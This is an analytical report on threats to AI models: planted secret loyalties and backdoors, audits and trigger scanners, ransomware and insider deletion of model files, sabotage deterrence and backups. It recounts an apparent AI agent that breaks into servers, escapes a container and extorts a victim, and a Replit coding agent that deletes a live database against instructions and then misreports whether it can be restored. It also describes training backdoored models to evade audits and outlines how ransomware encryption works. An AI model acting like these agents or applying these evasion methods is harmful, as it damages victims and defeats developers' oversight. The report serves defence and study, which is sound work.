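The secret loyalties that best support Kwon's claim about audits come from Lamerton and Roger's *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026). They trained Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to favour one politician. If a user expressed extreme views that might help that politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them, even violently. Otherwise the models behaved like normal assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of new test conversations meant to trigger it and at most 2.5% of those that weren't.

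The researchers then audited the models as if they knew less than they did. They tried five techniques, including asking direct questions and writing the start of the model's answer, and collected 30 responses per model with each. Without the politician's name, they found nothing, even when they used what they knew about which conversations would activate the loyalty. When they used the name, success rates ranged from zero to 17%.

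These figures may overstate how well the loyalty was hidden. Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditing agent, and found that the loyalty activated less reliably in Petri's conversations than in their own tests. An auditor can't observe behaviour that doesn't occur, but a loyalty that rarely appears is also less useful to an attacker.

False alarms became a problem when the auditor was given both the politician and the activating conditions. Petri drew loyal behaviour from the smallest trained model in 40% of 20 conversations, but similar behaviour from the untrained version in 70%, so anyone relying on those percentages would have suspected the wrong model. Comparing results across politicians was more informative. Using the five fixed techniques, the researchers got loyal responses from the 7-billion-parameter model 18% of the time for its own politician and 4% to 8% for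 four others.

Models can also develop something like loyalty without an attacker. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight frontier models from different laboratories and found that they tended to favour their supervisor, despite explicit instructions to be objective. A test for loyalty to a chief executive could easily pick up this tendency, so auditors should put several people in the same role and compare the results.

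Lamerton and Roger had more success when they examined the training data. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, to rate how worrying 100 transcripts from each training set were. When 12.5% of the set was poisoned, five of the seven transcripts with the highest rating were poisoned. When 3.125% was poisoned, one of the top three was. Each sample contained two false alarms, or about 2% of the harmless transcripts. At that rate, a large dataset would again produce more false alarms than people could check. The poisoning was also easier to spot than subtle favouritism, because the poisoned transcripts encouraged extremism.

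### Searching for the trigger

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for a trigger without knowing what the trigger does. It exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that created the backdoor:

1. The scanner prompts the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, which may include the trigger.
2. It picks out suspicious phrases from those fragments.
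3. It tests how each phrase affects the model. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its answer much more predictable.
4. It ranks the phrases by the strength of these effects.

The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* relays results in which the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

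Those 41 models had backdoors that produced a fixed response. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner has more trouble with backdoors whose output varies, such as those that generate insecure code, which would be more useful to most attackers. The largest model Microsoft tested had 14 billion parameters.

The scanner may also struggle when the trigger is a theme. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner's first step on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated passages was related to the backdoor. The researchers didn't run the complete scanner on this model, but its later steps can only rank what the first one finds.

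A developer can also try a long list of possible triggers. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, tested this on some of the roughly 800 backdoored models they had built, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They took about 24,000 random tokens, added the real trigger and tried each candidate on about 150 prompts. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. More sophisticated searches, which used the model's gradients to construct a trigger, found ordinary jailbreaks but never the real trigger.

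Trying every token takes about 3.6 million responses per model, which is feasible for a large developer but only works for one-token triggers. The same 24,000 tokens can form nearly 14 trillion sequences of three, and a real defender wouldn't have the right trigger on the list.

Many false triggers also scored well. One Qwen model classified prompts as safe or unsafe, and 97% of random tokens made it label unsafe prompts as safe. On another Qwen model, with a different backdoor, the real trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues removed most false triggers by measuring how each candidate changed the link between the model's weights and the behaviour under attack. This filter kept nearly all the real triggers, but the cut-off in their results is looser than the one in their method description, so the filter should be tested on new models.

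Hughes and colleagues suggest treating a model that is unusually easy to jailbreak as suspicious. Such a model may be worth investigating, but guardrails can be weak without sabotage, as DeepSeek's R1 illustrates. Another possible warning sign was a shift of up to 10 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. They measured this shift against a matching clean model, which the defenders in their scenario don't have, though a developer with a checkpoint from before the attack might have one.

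One of their backdoors made the model negative whenever a user discussed Elon Musk, with no special phrase needed. Trying a list of random tokens would be unlikely to expose this, but a tester who already suspected bias about Musk could find it with a few questions.

### Looking inside the model

White-box methods examine a model's weights or its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. The simplest is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results to get a score. Researchers choose the fixed numbers by comparing activations from contrasting examples.

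After *Sleeper Agents*, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found that probes could detect when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. They reported an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen bad case would score higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time. The probes worked even when the researchers built them from general examples that didn't reveal the trigger. But a probe gives a warning only when somebody uses the trigger, so it doesn't help a developer find the trigger before release. Monitoring with probes or other tools could block harmful actions after release, unless the attacker has corrupted the monitor too.

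Sparse autoencoders give more detail by breaking activations into separate features, some of which people can interpret. *LLM Forensics* (2026) applied them to models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But some of the features that detected the trigger did not control the language switch, so removing those might leave the backdoor working. The researchers also knew the trigger, which made the relevant features much easier to find.

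It isn't known how well these methods would work against an attacker who prepared for them. To hide backdoors from inspection, Hughes and colleagues trained some backdoored models to keep their activations close to a clean model's when the trigger was absent. Backdoors that made answers more negative often still worked after this training, but attempts to plant one that stopped the model refusing harmful requests mostly failed. The same training also roughly halved the general test scores of the 8-billion-parameter model.

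### Audit exercises

In an audit exercise, one group plants a hidden objective in a model and another tries to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a well-known one in 2025. According to Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, only auditors with the model's weights and training data found the objective. The team that could only question the model failed. The experiment was very small, with one planted objective, but most outside auditors have no more access than the team that failed.

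In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so they could repeat the exercise many times. They planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty, in each of 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, and trained the models not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. The table shows selected results.

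| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A second model writing passages for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A second model writing prompts that made the target produce a user's message | 53.2% |
| Summaries of Petri's conversations | 30.9% |
| Altered activations intended to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

The investigator made ten guesses in each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. A successful run could therefore include nine wrong guesses. A developer can use a 58% success rate to decide what to investigate next, but not to judge how far to trust any one guess.

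Success depended heavily on how the team had planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded on more than 80% of the models that had learned it from documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all if they had also received the stronger training against confessing. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of document-trained models but were often useless or harmful elsewhere. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator sometimes got good evidence from a tool but failed to draw the right conclusion.

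These results are consistent with the 2025 exercise. AuditBench compared ways of examining a finished model, while the successful teams in 2025 also had the training data for the model they examined.

### Does the defender have the advantage?

A developer appears well placed to find hidden behaviour in its own model, because it has the training data and checkpoints from before and after the attack and can test the model as often as it likes. Banerjee gives more reasons for optimism in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*. Defenders can plant loyalties in their own test models and study the traces. Rival companies' models can check one another's work, since one attacker is unlikely to have corrupted them all. There are also few plausible principals. Banerjee suggests about 25 high-priority ones, or 500 to 2,000 if the list includes every insider who could tamper with training.

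Banerjee argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, in which a model develops unwanted aims by accident. This is a weaker claim than that defenders will usually beat attackers.

The evidence is strongest for training data, which helped in both Marks's exercise and Lamerton and Roger's experiment. It is weaker for practising on loyalties that investigators train into models themselves. AuditBench's tools worked well on models trained one way and poorly on models trained another, so this practice may not help much if the attacker used a different training method.

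A short list of principals makes the search easier, but the auditor also has to guess which situations activate the loyalty. Lamerton and Roger propose testing every plausible combination of principal and situation, with about 20 automated conversations for each. With 100 situations, that would take 50,000 conversations for 25 principals and 4 million for 2,000. If 1% of the combinations gave a false alarm, even the smaller search would produce 25 false leads.

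The more serious objection is that the attacker may be an insider with the same data, checkpoints and tests as the defenders. Banerjee worries most about company leaders and state-backed insiders. An insider could run the company's own audits on the corrupted model and keep training it until it passed. AuditBench did something similar, finding prompts that made its models confess and then training the models to resist them. Only the attacker knows the trigger, and an insider could also delete the poisoned data afterwards, which is one reason Hughes and colleagues designed their benchmark for defenders who don't have that data.

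The developer therefore keeps its advantage only if the people who train the model can't alter the evidence. Staff outside the training team could hold copies of the data and checkpoints and compare the model's behaviour before and after each stage. To guard against the company's own leaders, an outside auditor would need the same access.

Outside auditors can have motives of their own. Dillingham and colleagues point out that the US agencies best placed to evaluate frontier models all belong to the executive branch, which might itself want a model that favours it. They propose an independent technical team that reports to Congress.

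## Encrypting and deleting model files

Encrypting or deleting a model's files takes much less preparation than planting hidden behaviour in the model. In 2024, an engineer in Beijing deleted years of a company's AI work with one command.

### How ransomware locks files

Ransomware has to make files unreadable to the victim but recoverable for the attacker. Most of it combines two kinds of encryption. The first is fast and uses the same key to lock and unlock. The second is slow but uses a key pair, as digital signatures do: anyone with the public key can lock data, and only the holder of the private key can unlock it. A typical attack works like this:

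1. The attacker creates a key pair, keeps the private key and builds the public key into the program.
2. On the victim's machine, the program generates a random key and encrypts the files with it.
3. The program locks the random key with the public key, saves the locked copy and erases the original.
4. If the victim pays, the attacker uses the private key to recover the random key, which unlocks the files.

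The program carries everything it needs for the first three steps, so it can lock files on a network with no outside connection.

A model's size doesn't protect it much. A program that encrypts 1 GB a second would take about 33 minutes to encrypt 2 TB of weights. Many ransomware programs encrypt only parts of each large file, which is enough to stop other software from using it. At the same speed, encrypting 5% of the weights would take less than two minutes.

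A wiper has no built-in way to restore the files it attacks. It may delete them or write other data over them. Ordinary deletion often removes only the record of where a file is stored, so a specialist can sometimes recover the contents before something else overwrites them. Overwriting the file prevents this, and so does encrypting it properly and then losing the key, even by accident.

### Ransomware that nobody can unlock

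NotPetya, the 2017 attack that RAND cites, looked like ransomware. It showed victims a ransom demand and an identification code to send to the attackers. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that the code was random and unrelated to the encryption key, so the attackers couldn't have used it to decrypt the victims' data. The American and British governments later blamed the Russian military for the attack.

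A more recent case may have resulted from incompetence. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes an extortion attempt that Michael Clark believes an AI agent carried out from start to finish. Clark directs threat research at Sysdig, which sells security software, and JADEPUFFER is Sysdig's name for the operator. The agent broke into a server running Langflow, an open-source tool for building applications around language models, and used that server to attack a separate database server.

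There it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, which the owner's programs used to run and find one another. It deleted the originals and their history, then left a ransom note. The agent's code had generated a random key and displayed it once, but never stored it or sent it anywhere. Clark concludes that the victim could not recover the records even by paying. A log of the attacker's session might have captured the key when it was displayed, but a victim couldn't count on that.

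The payment might not have reached the attacker either. The Bitcoin address in the note is a standard example from developer documentation, so a language model could have reproduced it from its training data. It is also a working address that has received about 46 bitcoin. Clark can't tell whether the operator owns it or the agent made a mistake.

The agent then deleted whole databases. It wrote in a code comment that it had already copied the data to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of this. The victim could therefore have paid, through a stranger's address, for a key that no longer existed and to prevent the release of data that had apparently never been copied.

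### ENCFORGE

Soon after Sysdig published these findings, the same operator returned to the same Langflow server with a purpose-built program called ENCFORGE. In *JADEPUFFER evolves*, Clark (2026) reported on 20 July that ENCFORGE targets about 180 file types. These include checkpoints from the main machine-learning libraries, compressed models for personal computers, training datasets and vector indexes, which help software find text or images with similar meanings. They also include ordinary databases and documents.

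ENCFORGE's instructions for adding more file types to the list use AI files as examples, including the small sets of extra weights that people make when they fine-tune a model. Clark reasonably takes this as evidence that the program's author had AI systems in mind. It is weaker evidence of how much the danger has grown, because many older ransomware programs encrypt nearly everything except the files a computer needs to run, and would lock a model along with the rest.

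ENCFORGE uses the two kinds of encryption described above, so its operator should be able to unlock the files, unlike in the first attack. The ransom note gives victims seven days to make contact before the operator deletes the key. The program has no network functions, so it can't send files, and Clark found no website for publishing stolen data. Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* contrasts this with most commercial ransomware operations, which also threaten to leak the data they have copied. But the agent had collected passwords and cloud keys before it tried to deploy ENCFORGE, so a victim would still have to consider whether the agent had taken files by other means.

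Clark overstates the damage when he writes that encrypted model files can't be restored, since he explains later in the same post that a backup would bring back an earlier version. A company loses only the work done since its last backup, or the whole model if it has no backup. Sysdig estimates that rebuilding a model costs up to $500,000. Diana Kelley of the AI security company Noma Security told SC Media, in *JADEPUFFER agentic ransomware returns, targets AI assets with ENCFORGE payload*, that attackers go after whatever a business values most. Both Sysdig and Noma Security have a commercial reason to emphasise the danger.

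There is fairly good evidence that an AI agent carried out the attacks. In the first attack, the code was full of comments explaining why each step was worth taking, which people rarely write in code they will use once. The agent also fixed a failed login in 31 seconds. In the second, it responded to a failed download by writing six scripts in under five and a half minutes, each fixing a fault in the one before. A person working with an AI coding assistant might leave similar comments, but would struggle to diagnose unfamiliar errors so quickly. Clark couldn't see the agent's instructions, so it isn't clear how much a person had decided in advance.

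### Did anyone lose a model?

The Langflow server was probably a decoy, which security companies often set up to watch attackers. Clark mentions text "planted" for the agent to read and a stolen file saved "inside the jail" and logged as a captured artifact, though he doesn't call the server a decoy. The server also still had the same flaw when the operator came back after Sysdig had publicly described the first attack, and a real owner would probably have fixed it by then.

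The database server in the first attack seems to have been real. Clark calls it the victim's production server and conceals the names of its databases. However, his account of the damage comes from code captured on the Langflow server, and he doesn't report inspecting the database server. The AI Incident Database's *Langflow* entry says that the attack "allegedly" left the victim's systems damaged and unrecoverable. Nothing in Clark's account suggests that the databases held a model.

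It isn't clear that ENCFORGE locked any files. The agent's attempt to download the program failed. Sysdig's researchers later obtained it from the attacker's server under a slightly different name from the one the agent had requested. Clark says that after the failed download, the agent found a working way out of the container, the sealed-off compartment in which Langflow ran, and wrote a script to start the encryption. Help Net Security's *JadePuffer returns with ransomware built to target AI models and infrastructure* (2026) reports that the second attempt to deploy ENCFORGE succeeded. The agent's script was supposed to count the locked files, but Clark gives no count.

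He also names no victim of ENCFORGE. The software company ManageEngine notes that Sysdig hasn't disclosed how many organisations the operator has attacked, and advises treating JADEPUFFER as one operator with two published campaigns. The analysis establishes that somebody has built ransomware to target AI models, but not that any developer has lost a model to it.

### The Beijing deletion

An engineer in Beijing destroyed real models without breaking in or asking for money. Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) gives the fullest account. The engineer, surnamed Wang, worked in the AI drama department of a technology company in the Dongcheng district. Between 23 July and 5 August 2024, the department told its staff three times to move their files from one group of servers to another, after which it would give up its right to use the old group. Wang acknowledged the messages.

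On the afternoon of 3 September, he logged in to the old servers with his existing account and looked for his department's folder, but found nothing. He then tried to list the files of the AI games department, which used the same servers. When the system was slow to respond, he ran a command with full administrator rights to delete everything in the directory, then left work.

Maintenance staff noticed the problem and stopped the deletion 17 hours later. By then it had removed 89 TB of data, including training material that the games department had collected over several years and the company's own models for rendering images and turning text into 3D objects. The company's AI research stopped.

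The deletion averaged about 5 TB an hour. If it ran at a steady rate, an alarm after the first hour would have saved about 94% of the lost data. A thief would have needed more than eight days to copy all the lost data over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection.

Wang said he had thought the data was no longer needed. 北京新闻's *程序员为干私活，恶意删除公司海量AI核心数据，被判五年十个月* (2026) describes his defence as a claim of accidental deletion, which prosecutors rebutted with messages from his phone. Wang had promised to let another engineer, Gao, run a model on the company's machines, and prosecutors concluded that he deleted the files to make room for it. More than a month later, he told Gao he would dare to do it again.

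In March 2026, a court convicted Wang of damaging a computer information system, sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and ordered him to pay his employer about 204,000 yuan (roughly $30,000). A higher court dismissed his appeal on 26 June, according to 长江云新闻's *一条代码17小时删掉公司89TB的AI模型及训练数据* (2026), which relays a report from the prosecutors' newspaper. The public account therefore comes largely from the prosecution, though two courts accepted it.

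The damages cover the labour and computing used to repair the data, so they don't measure the value of the lost files. The news reports also don't specify how much the company recovered.

The company had made two ordinary mistakes. Wang's account still worked four weeks after the last notice about the move, and it could delete another department's files. Correcting either one would probably have prevented the loss.

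### Other deletions

Other companies have suffered similar attacks on ordinary business data. In 2018, database administrator Han Bing deleted data from four servers at Lianjia, a large Chinese property broker. ITPro's *IT admin deletes company’s databases and is jailed for seven years* reports that tens of thousands of employees went without pay for an extended period. Red Hot Cyber's *US Brothers Accused of Destroying 96 Databases with AI* (2025) reports that the US Department of Justice has accused twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter of deleting 96 databases of government information after leaving their jobs at a federal contractor. If the charges are true, that employer also failed to revoke the brothers' access in time.

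AI agents have deleted data without any malicious instruction. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted the live database for a business application he was building, even though he had told it to make no changes. The agent then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. An agent with permission to delete old checkpoints could make the same kind of mistake with a model.

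The table separates what each case shows about destruction from what it shows about models.

| Case | Who did it | What was destroyed | Was a model lost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| JADEPUFFER, first attack | Apparently an AI agent working for a criminal | Configuration records and databases | None reported |
| ENCFORGE | The same operator | Unclear, on what was probably a decoy | None reported |
| Beijing | An employee | 89 TB of models and training data | Yes |
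| Lianjia | An employee | Financial data | No |
| Replit | An AI agent, by mistake | A customer's live database | No |

The Beijing company made games and short dramas with AI, so even the one confirmed loss of models is a poor guide to what would happen at a developer of the largest models. Such a developer probably keeps more copies and monitors its storage more closely, but it also has more staff and agents with write access to that storage, and losing its models would do it far more harm.

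### Payment, grievances and delay

A criminal who wants a ransom needs the victim to believe that paying will bring the files back. Software like the first JADEPUFFER program reduces a gang's income, because victims who hear that the gang can't unlock files have no reason to pay. Criminals also have little reason to prefer an AI developer to a hospital or a factory, unless they think the developer's files are worth more or it has neglected its backups.

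Insiders are less predictable. ByteDance accused its intern of acting out of resentment. Wang wanted disk space, and the games department's models were taking it up. A developer can't estimate this risk from the value of its models alone, since the person who deletes them may not care about their value.

A state might destroy a model to delay a rival, as Stuxnet was meant to delay Iran's nuclear programme. It might also want to punish someone. The US director of national intelligence blamed Iran for the attack on the Sands casino company, which came after its owner, Sheldon Adelson, suggested that America should set off a nuclear weapon in the Iranian desert. A state doesn't need to make a profit, but it can leave a ransom note to hide its motive, so investigators shouldn't assume that an attacker who demands money is after money.

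A state that wants to delay an AI developer may achieve little by deleting its files. Suppose the developer saves a copy of its training run every day in a place the attacker can't reach. Destroying every other copy would set the developer back by at most a day of training, plus the time it takes to clean its systems and start again. Wrecking the chips or the power supply could stop the run for much longer. Large electrical transformers, for example, often take more than a year to replace.

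### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

One proposal would use the threat of this kind of sabotage to keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack one another because each could destroy the other in return.

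The three authors argue that a state would fear a rival that was about to build an AI far more capable than people. The rival might use it to gain overwhelming military power, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. Either prospect would give other states a strong reason to stop the project first. Each major power knows this, so none should expect a sudden bid for dominance to succeed, and each has a reason to hold back. They think something like this standoff already exists, because large AI projects are easy to sabotage.

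They describe a ladder of escalating responses. A state would begin by spying on the rival project. It could then sabotage it covertly, for example by having hackers or insiders degrade a training run. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's computers or power supply over a network, and finally bomb the building. The authors want states to keep the standoff stable by making the ladder clear to one another, building data centres far from cities and allowing some inspection of what happens inside them.

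Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of IAPS, among others, doubt that mutual sabotage would work. One difficulty is deciding when to act. A nuclear launch is a distinct event that satellites can detect, but a training run that produces a dangerous model may look much like one that doesn't. A state therefore risks attacking a harmless project if it acts too early, or being too late if it waits for proof. Better algorithms can also make a model more capable without any visible change to the data centre.

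Sabotage also probably wouldn't stop a determined state for long. The state could spread its training across several sites, keep copies of its checkpoints offline and start again. Its researchers would still know how they had built the model. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of terrible punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on a state being able to set a rival back again and again. A state that expects repeated sabotage has a reason to hide its work.

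Escalation is the most serious danger. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country would be an act of war, and even a covert cyberattack could provoke retaliation if the victim identified the attacker. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that the threat alone would deter rivals, and that milder measures would make more severe ones unnecessary. That is plausible if covert sabotage works reliably, but if it delays a rival only briefly, a frightened government would have to consider force sooner.

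Armed forces have already hit data centres. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Amazon reported that drones had struck two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged another in Bahrain. The attacks damaged buildings and cut power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. These facilities provided general cloud computing, so the strikes are evidence that data centres are vulnerable in a war, not that states are enforcing limits on AI.

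MAIM also conflicts with ordinary security advice. A developer that guards its network well and keeps backups beyond an attacker's reach is much safer from criminals and angry employees. But those same measures make it harder for a foreign government to sabotage the developer quietly, which removes the least dangerous steps from MAIM's escalation ladder.

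## Extortion, backups and the cost of a lost model

The cost of losing a model depends mostly on what survives the attack and how quickly the developer can get the model working again.

### What has to survive

A developer can run a finished model without several of the things it would need to continue training it or to build it again.

| Missing item | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|
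| Weights | Train the model again, if the data and code survive |
| Optimizer state | Run the model, or resume training less smoothly |
| Training data | Run the model, but not repeat its training |
| Code and settings | Run the model once engineers have rewritten the software |
| Decryption keys | Nothing with the files those keys protect |

In the 13-billion-parameter model that Maurya and colleagues measured, the optimizer state took up nearly six times as much space as the weights. By the same ratio, a model with 2 TB of weights would have checkpoints of about 14 TB. Backing up only the weights would save about 85% of that space. Training could still resume, but it might be unstable until the optimizer had rebuilt its state.

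Clark notes that companies commonly store training data on the same machine as the model. If ransomware locks both, the company has to go back to the base model it fine-tuned and reconstruct its own dataset before it can retrain.

### What a lost model costs

Suppose a developer's training cluster costs $100,000 an hour, enough for 50,000 GPUs at $2 an hour each, and an attacker destroys everything except the offline copies.

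| Offline copies | Most training lost | Cost of repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Every hour | 1 hour | $100,000 |
| Every 24 hours | 24 hours | $2.4 million |
| Every week | 7 days | $16.8 million |
| None, 90 days into the run | 90 days | $216 million |

An attack at a random moment would destroy about $1.2 million worth of training on average for the developer with daily copies. But the cluster also costs money while it stands idle. If staff need two weeks to remove the intruder and rebuild the systems, that adds $33.6 million, which is 14 times the cost of the most training the developer could lose. Once it has daily copies, the developer gains more by recovering faster than by copying more often.

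Sysdig's estimate for a fine-tuned company model is far lower, at $75,000 to $500,000 for the engineers' time and cloud GPUs for several training runs. Clark writes "upwards of $500,000" in his introduction, but that figure is the top of the range in his detailed estimate. $500,000 would pay for only five hours on the cluster in the example.

Neither figure can be applied to the other case. A company that fine-tunes a model doesn't have to repeat the pre-training, because whoever built the base model probably still has it. The developer of the base model has no earlier model to start from. Clark calls the hardware cost of a single run relatively modest and attributes most of the expense to repeated experiments and labour, so cluster time is also a poor measure of what the smaller company loses. His estimate is for one model, and a company may keep several on the same storage.

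### Every backup is another copy to steal

Anyone who steals a backup complete enough to restore a model has the model, which is why RAND warns about extra copies. But a developer that keeps only one copy can lose the model to a single command.

Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance each year of breaking into any one storage site, and that breaking into one doesn't help with the others. The attacker can steal the model by breaking into a single site, but has to break into all of them to destroy it.

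| Copies, each at a separate site | Chance of theft | Chance of total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 0.0125% |

If sites are independent, keeping a second copy at another site nearly doubles the risk of theft but cuts the risk of total loss to a twentieth. Real sites are rarely that independent. If one administrator's account can delete files at three sites, an intruder who takes over that account can destroy three copies almost as easily as one. Different people with separate accounts should therefore control the backups.

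Encryption eases the conflict, because a thief can't use an encrypted backup without the key. The developer can then keep several backups without adding much to the risk of theft, as long as it stores the key elsewhere.

### Storage that an intruder can't rewrite

Immutable storage does not let anyone, even an administrator, change or delete a file before a set date. It stays connected to the network, so it can receive new checkpoints automatically. Its protection depends on the storage system's software and on nobody being able to close the whole account or destroy the machines.

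No network command can reach offline storage, such as a tape in a vault. But staff have to connect it to write a new copy, and an intruder may be waiting for that connection. Someone could also carry the tape away. At 1 GB a second, a 14 TB checkpoint takes just under four hours to write, so a daily copy is practical.

Clark recommends offline or immutable snapshots for models in use. Immutable snapshots have a drawback for developers worried about theft, who can't delete them early.

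Intruders look for backups, and Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) lists exploration near backup systems among the early warning signs of theft or encryption. Coveware helps companies respond to extortion and belongs to Veeam, which sells backup software.

### Dividing the key

If one person holds the key to the backups, a thief has to rob or recruit only that person, and the developer can't recover the backups if the key is lost. Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir described in 1979, reduces both risks.

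In a simple version, the key is a number, say 7. The developer picks a random slope and draws a line with that slope starting at height 7. If the slope is 3, the line reaches 10 after one step, 13 after two and 16 after three. Each of three employees gets one of these points. Any two of them can draw the line and see that it starts at 7. One employee alone learns nothing, because a line through a single point could start at any height. Real systems use much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around. To require three or more people, the developer can use a curve instead of a line.

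If any three of five shares can recover the key, the developer can lose two and still recover it. If each holder has an independent 5% chance of losing a share, the chance of losing at least three is about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single key. The same calculation applies to theft. Both results assume that the holders don't share an office safe or a password manager, because one fire or break-in could then destroy or expose several shares.

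This is harder to reconcile with RAND's WSL5 ban on key-recovery systems, because emergency key shares in a vault closely resemble one.

### Restoration drills

A developer doesn't know that a backup works until it has restored a model from it. A useful drill is run by staff who didn't make the backup. They assemble the key, load the checkpoint onto clean machines and check its signature, then resume training for a few hundred steps and compare the loss with the original log. If the optimizer state is missing or the data resumes in the wrong place, the loss will probably diverge from the log.

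Staff should also time the drill, because at $2.4 million a day a slow recovery soon costs more than the lost training. The drill creates a security risk because it brings the key shares together and puts a readable copy of the model on another set of machines. Staff need to guard those machines as carefully as the originals and erase them afterwards.

### When the backups contain the damage

A backup protects against tampering only if the developer made it before the tampering began. A checkpoint saved afterwards contains the corrupted weights and will still pass a signature check.

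Suppose someone corrupts the 90-day run on day 45 and the developer finds out on day 90. If the developer keeps only the last 30 daily copies, all of them are corrupted. If it also keeps a copy from day 30, it has to repeat 60 days of training, at a cost of $144 million. A copy from day 44 would cut that to $110.4 million. Most of the cost comes from repeating the 45 days of training before anyone noticed, which better backups can't reduce.

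Former ByteDance interns describe interference that allegedly went on for more than four months, which would defeat any one-month retention policy. Keeping a few checkpoints from throughout the run costs little by comparison, though each is another copy to guard. The developer also has to know when the tampering started and restore clean code and data along with the weights.

### Threats to publish

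A backup does not stop an attacker from publishing a stolen model, because the attacker still has a copy. The same is true of stolen training data and internal messages.

Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) traces one form of this crime to 2021, when the Cl0p gang exploited the file-transfer product Accellion to steal data from more than 100 organisations without encrypting anything. Coveware estimates that nearly a quarter of the victims paid, probably earning the gang tens of millions of dollars.

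A victim can test a decryption key after paying for it, but can't verify a promised deletion, because the attacker can delete one copy on video and keep another. Even a gang that never publishes the weights could sell them secretly to a rival company or a government.

Recent cases show that payment does not guarantee that stolen data will be deleted or that extortion will stop. When police took down the LockBit gang in February 2024, they found that it had kept data it had promised to delete. In June 2026 a group called Icarus stole customer records from the software company Klue. Coveware reports that somebody purportedly paid for their deletion, but a separate criminal group had samples of the data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* reports that the South African technology company MIP Holdings paid a gang called The Gentlemen to delete stolen data.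 The gang later began listing MIP's clients on its leak site to extort them too. A Coveware specialist told ASCII.jp of a victim who had paid eight times.

These cases show that a victim can't tell, when it pays, whether the criminals will delete its data as promised. They don't show how often criminals break that promise, since nobody hears about data that really is gone. Refusing to pay has consequences too, as when the Berlin state government turned down a demand for 30 bitcoin in 2026 and the attackers published about 5.8 TB of its data.

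### The Mercor breach

AI developers have already had to deal with data theft from a shared supplier, Mercor. The company recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In late March 2026, a hacking group called TeamPCP planted code to steal login credentials in LiteLLM, an open-source library for connecting applications to AI services. BeyondMachines' *Mercor AI Startup Hit by Supply Chain Attack via LiteLLM Compromise* explains that the group had first compromised a security scanner, which gave it the token needed to publish new versions of LiteLLM.

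Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) confirms that an intruder had access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded data. The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to 4 TB, including source code and database records, and offered it for auction. Copying 4 TB in a week would need an average of only about 53 megabits a second, so the claim is feasible, but Mercor hasn't confirmed it. Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026) reports that samples published by the gang appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

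The developers' main worry was that the data might reveal how they train their models. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor and that OpenAI and Anthropic investigated. Mercor had faced at least seven class-action lawsuits by 23 April, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). The plaintiffs say the breach exposed contractors' interview recordings and facial biometrics. Mercor disputes their claims.

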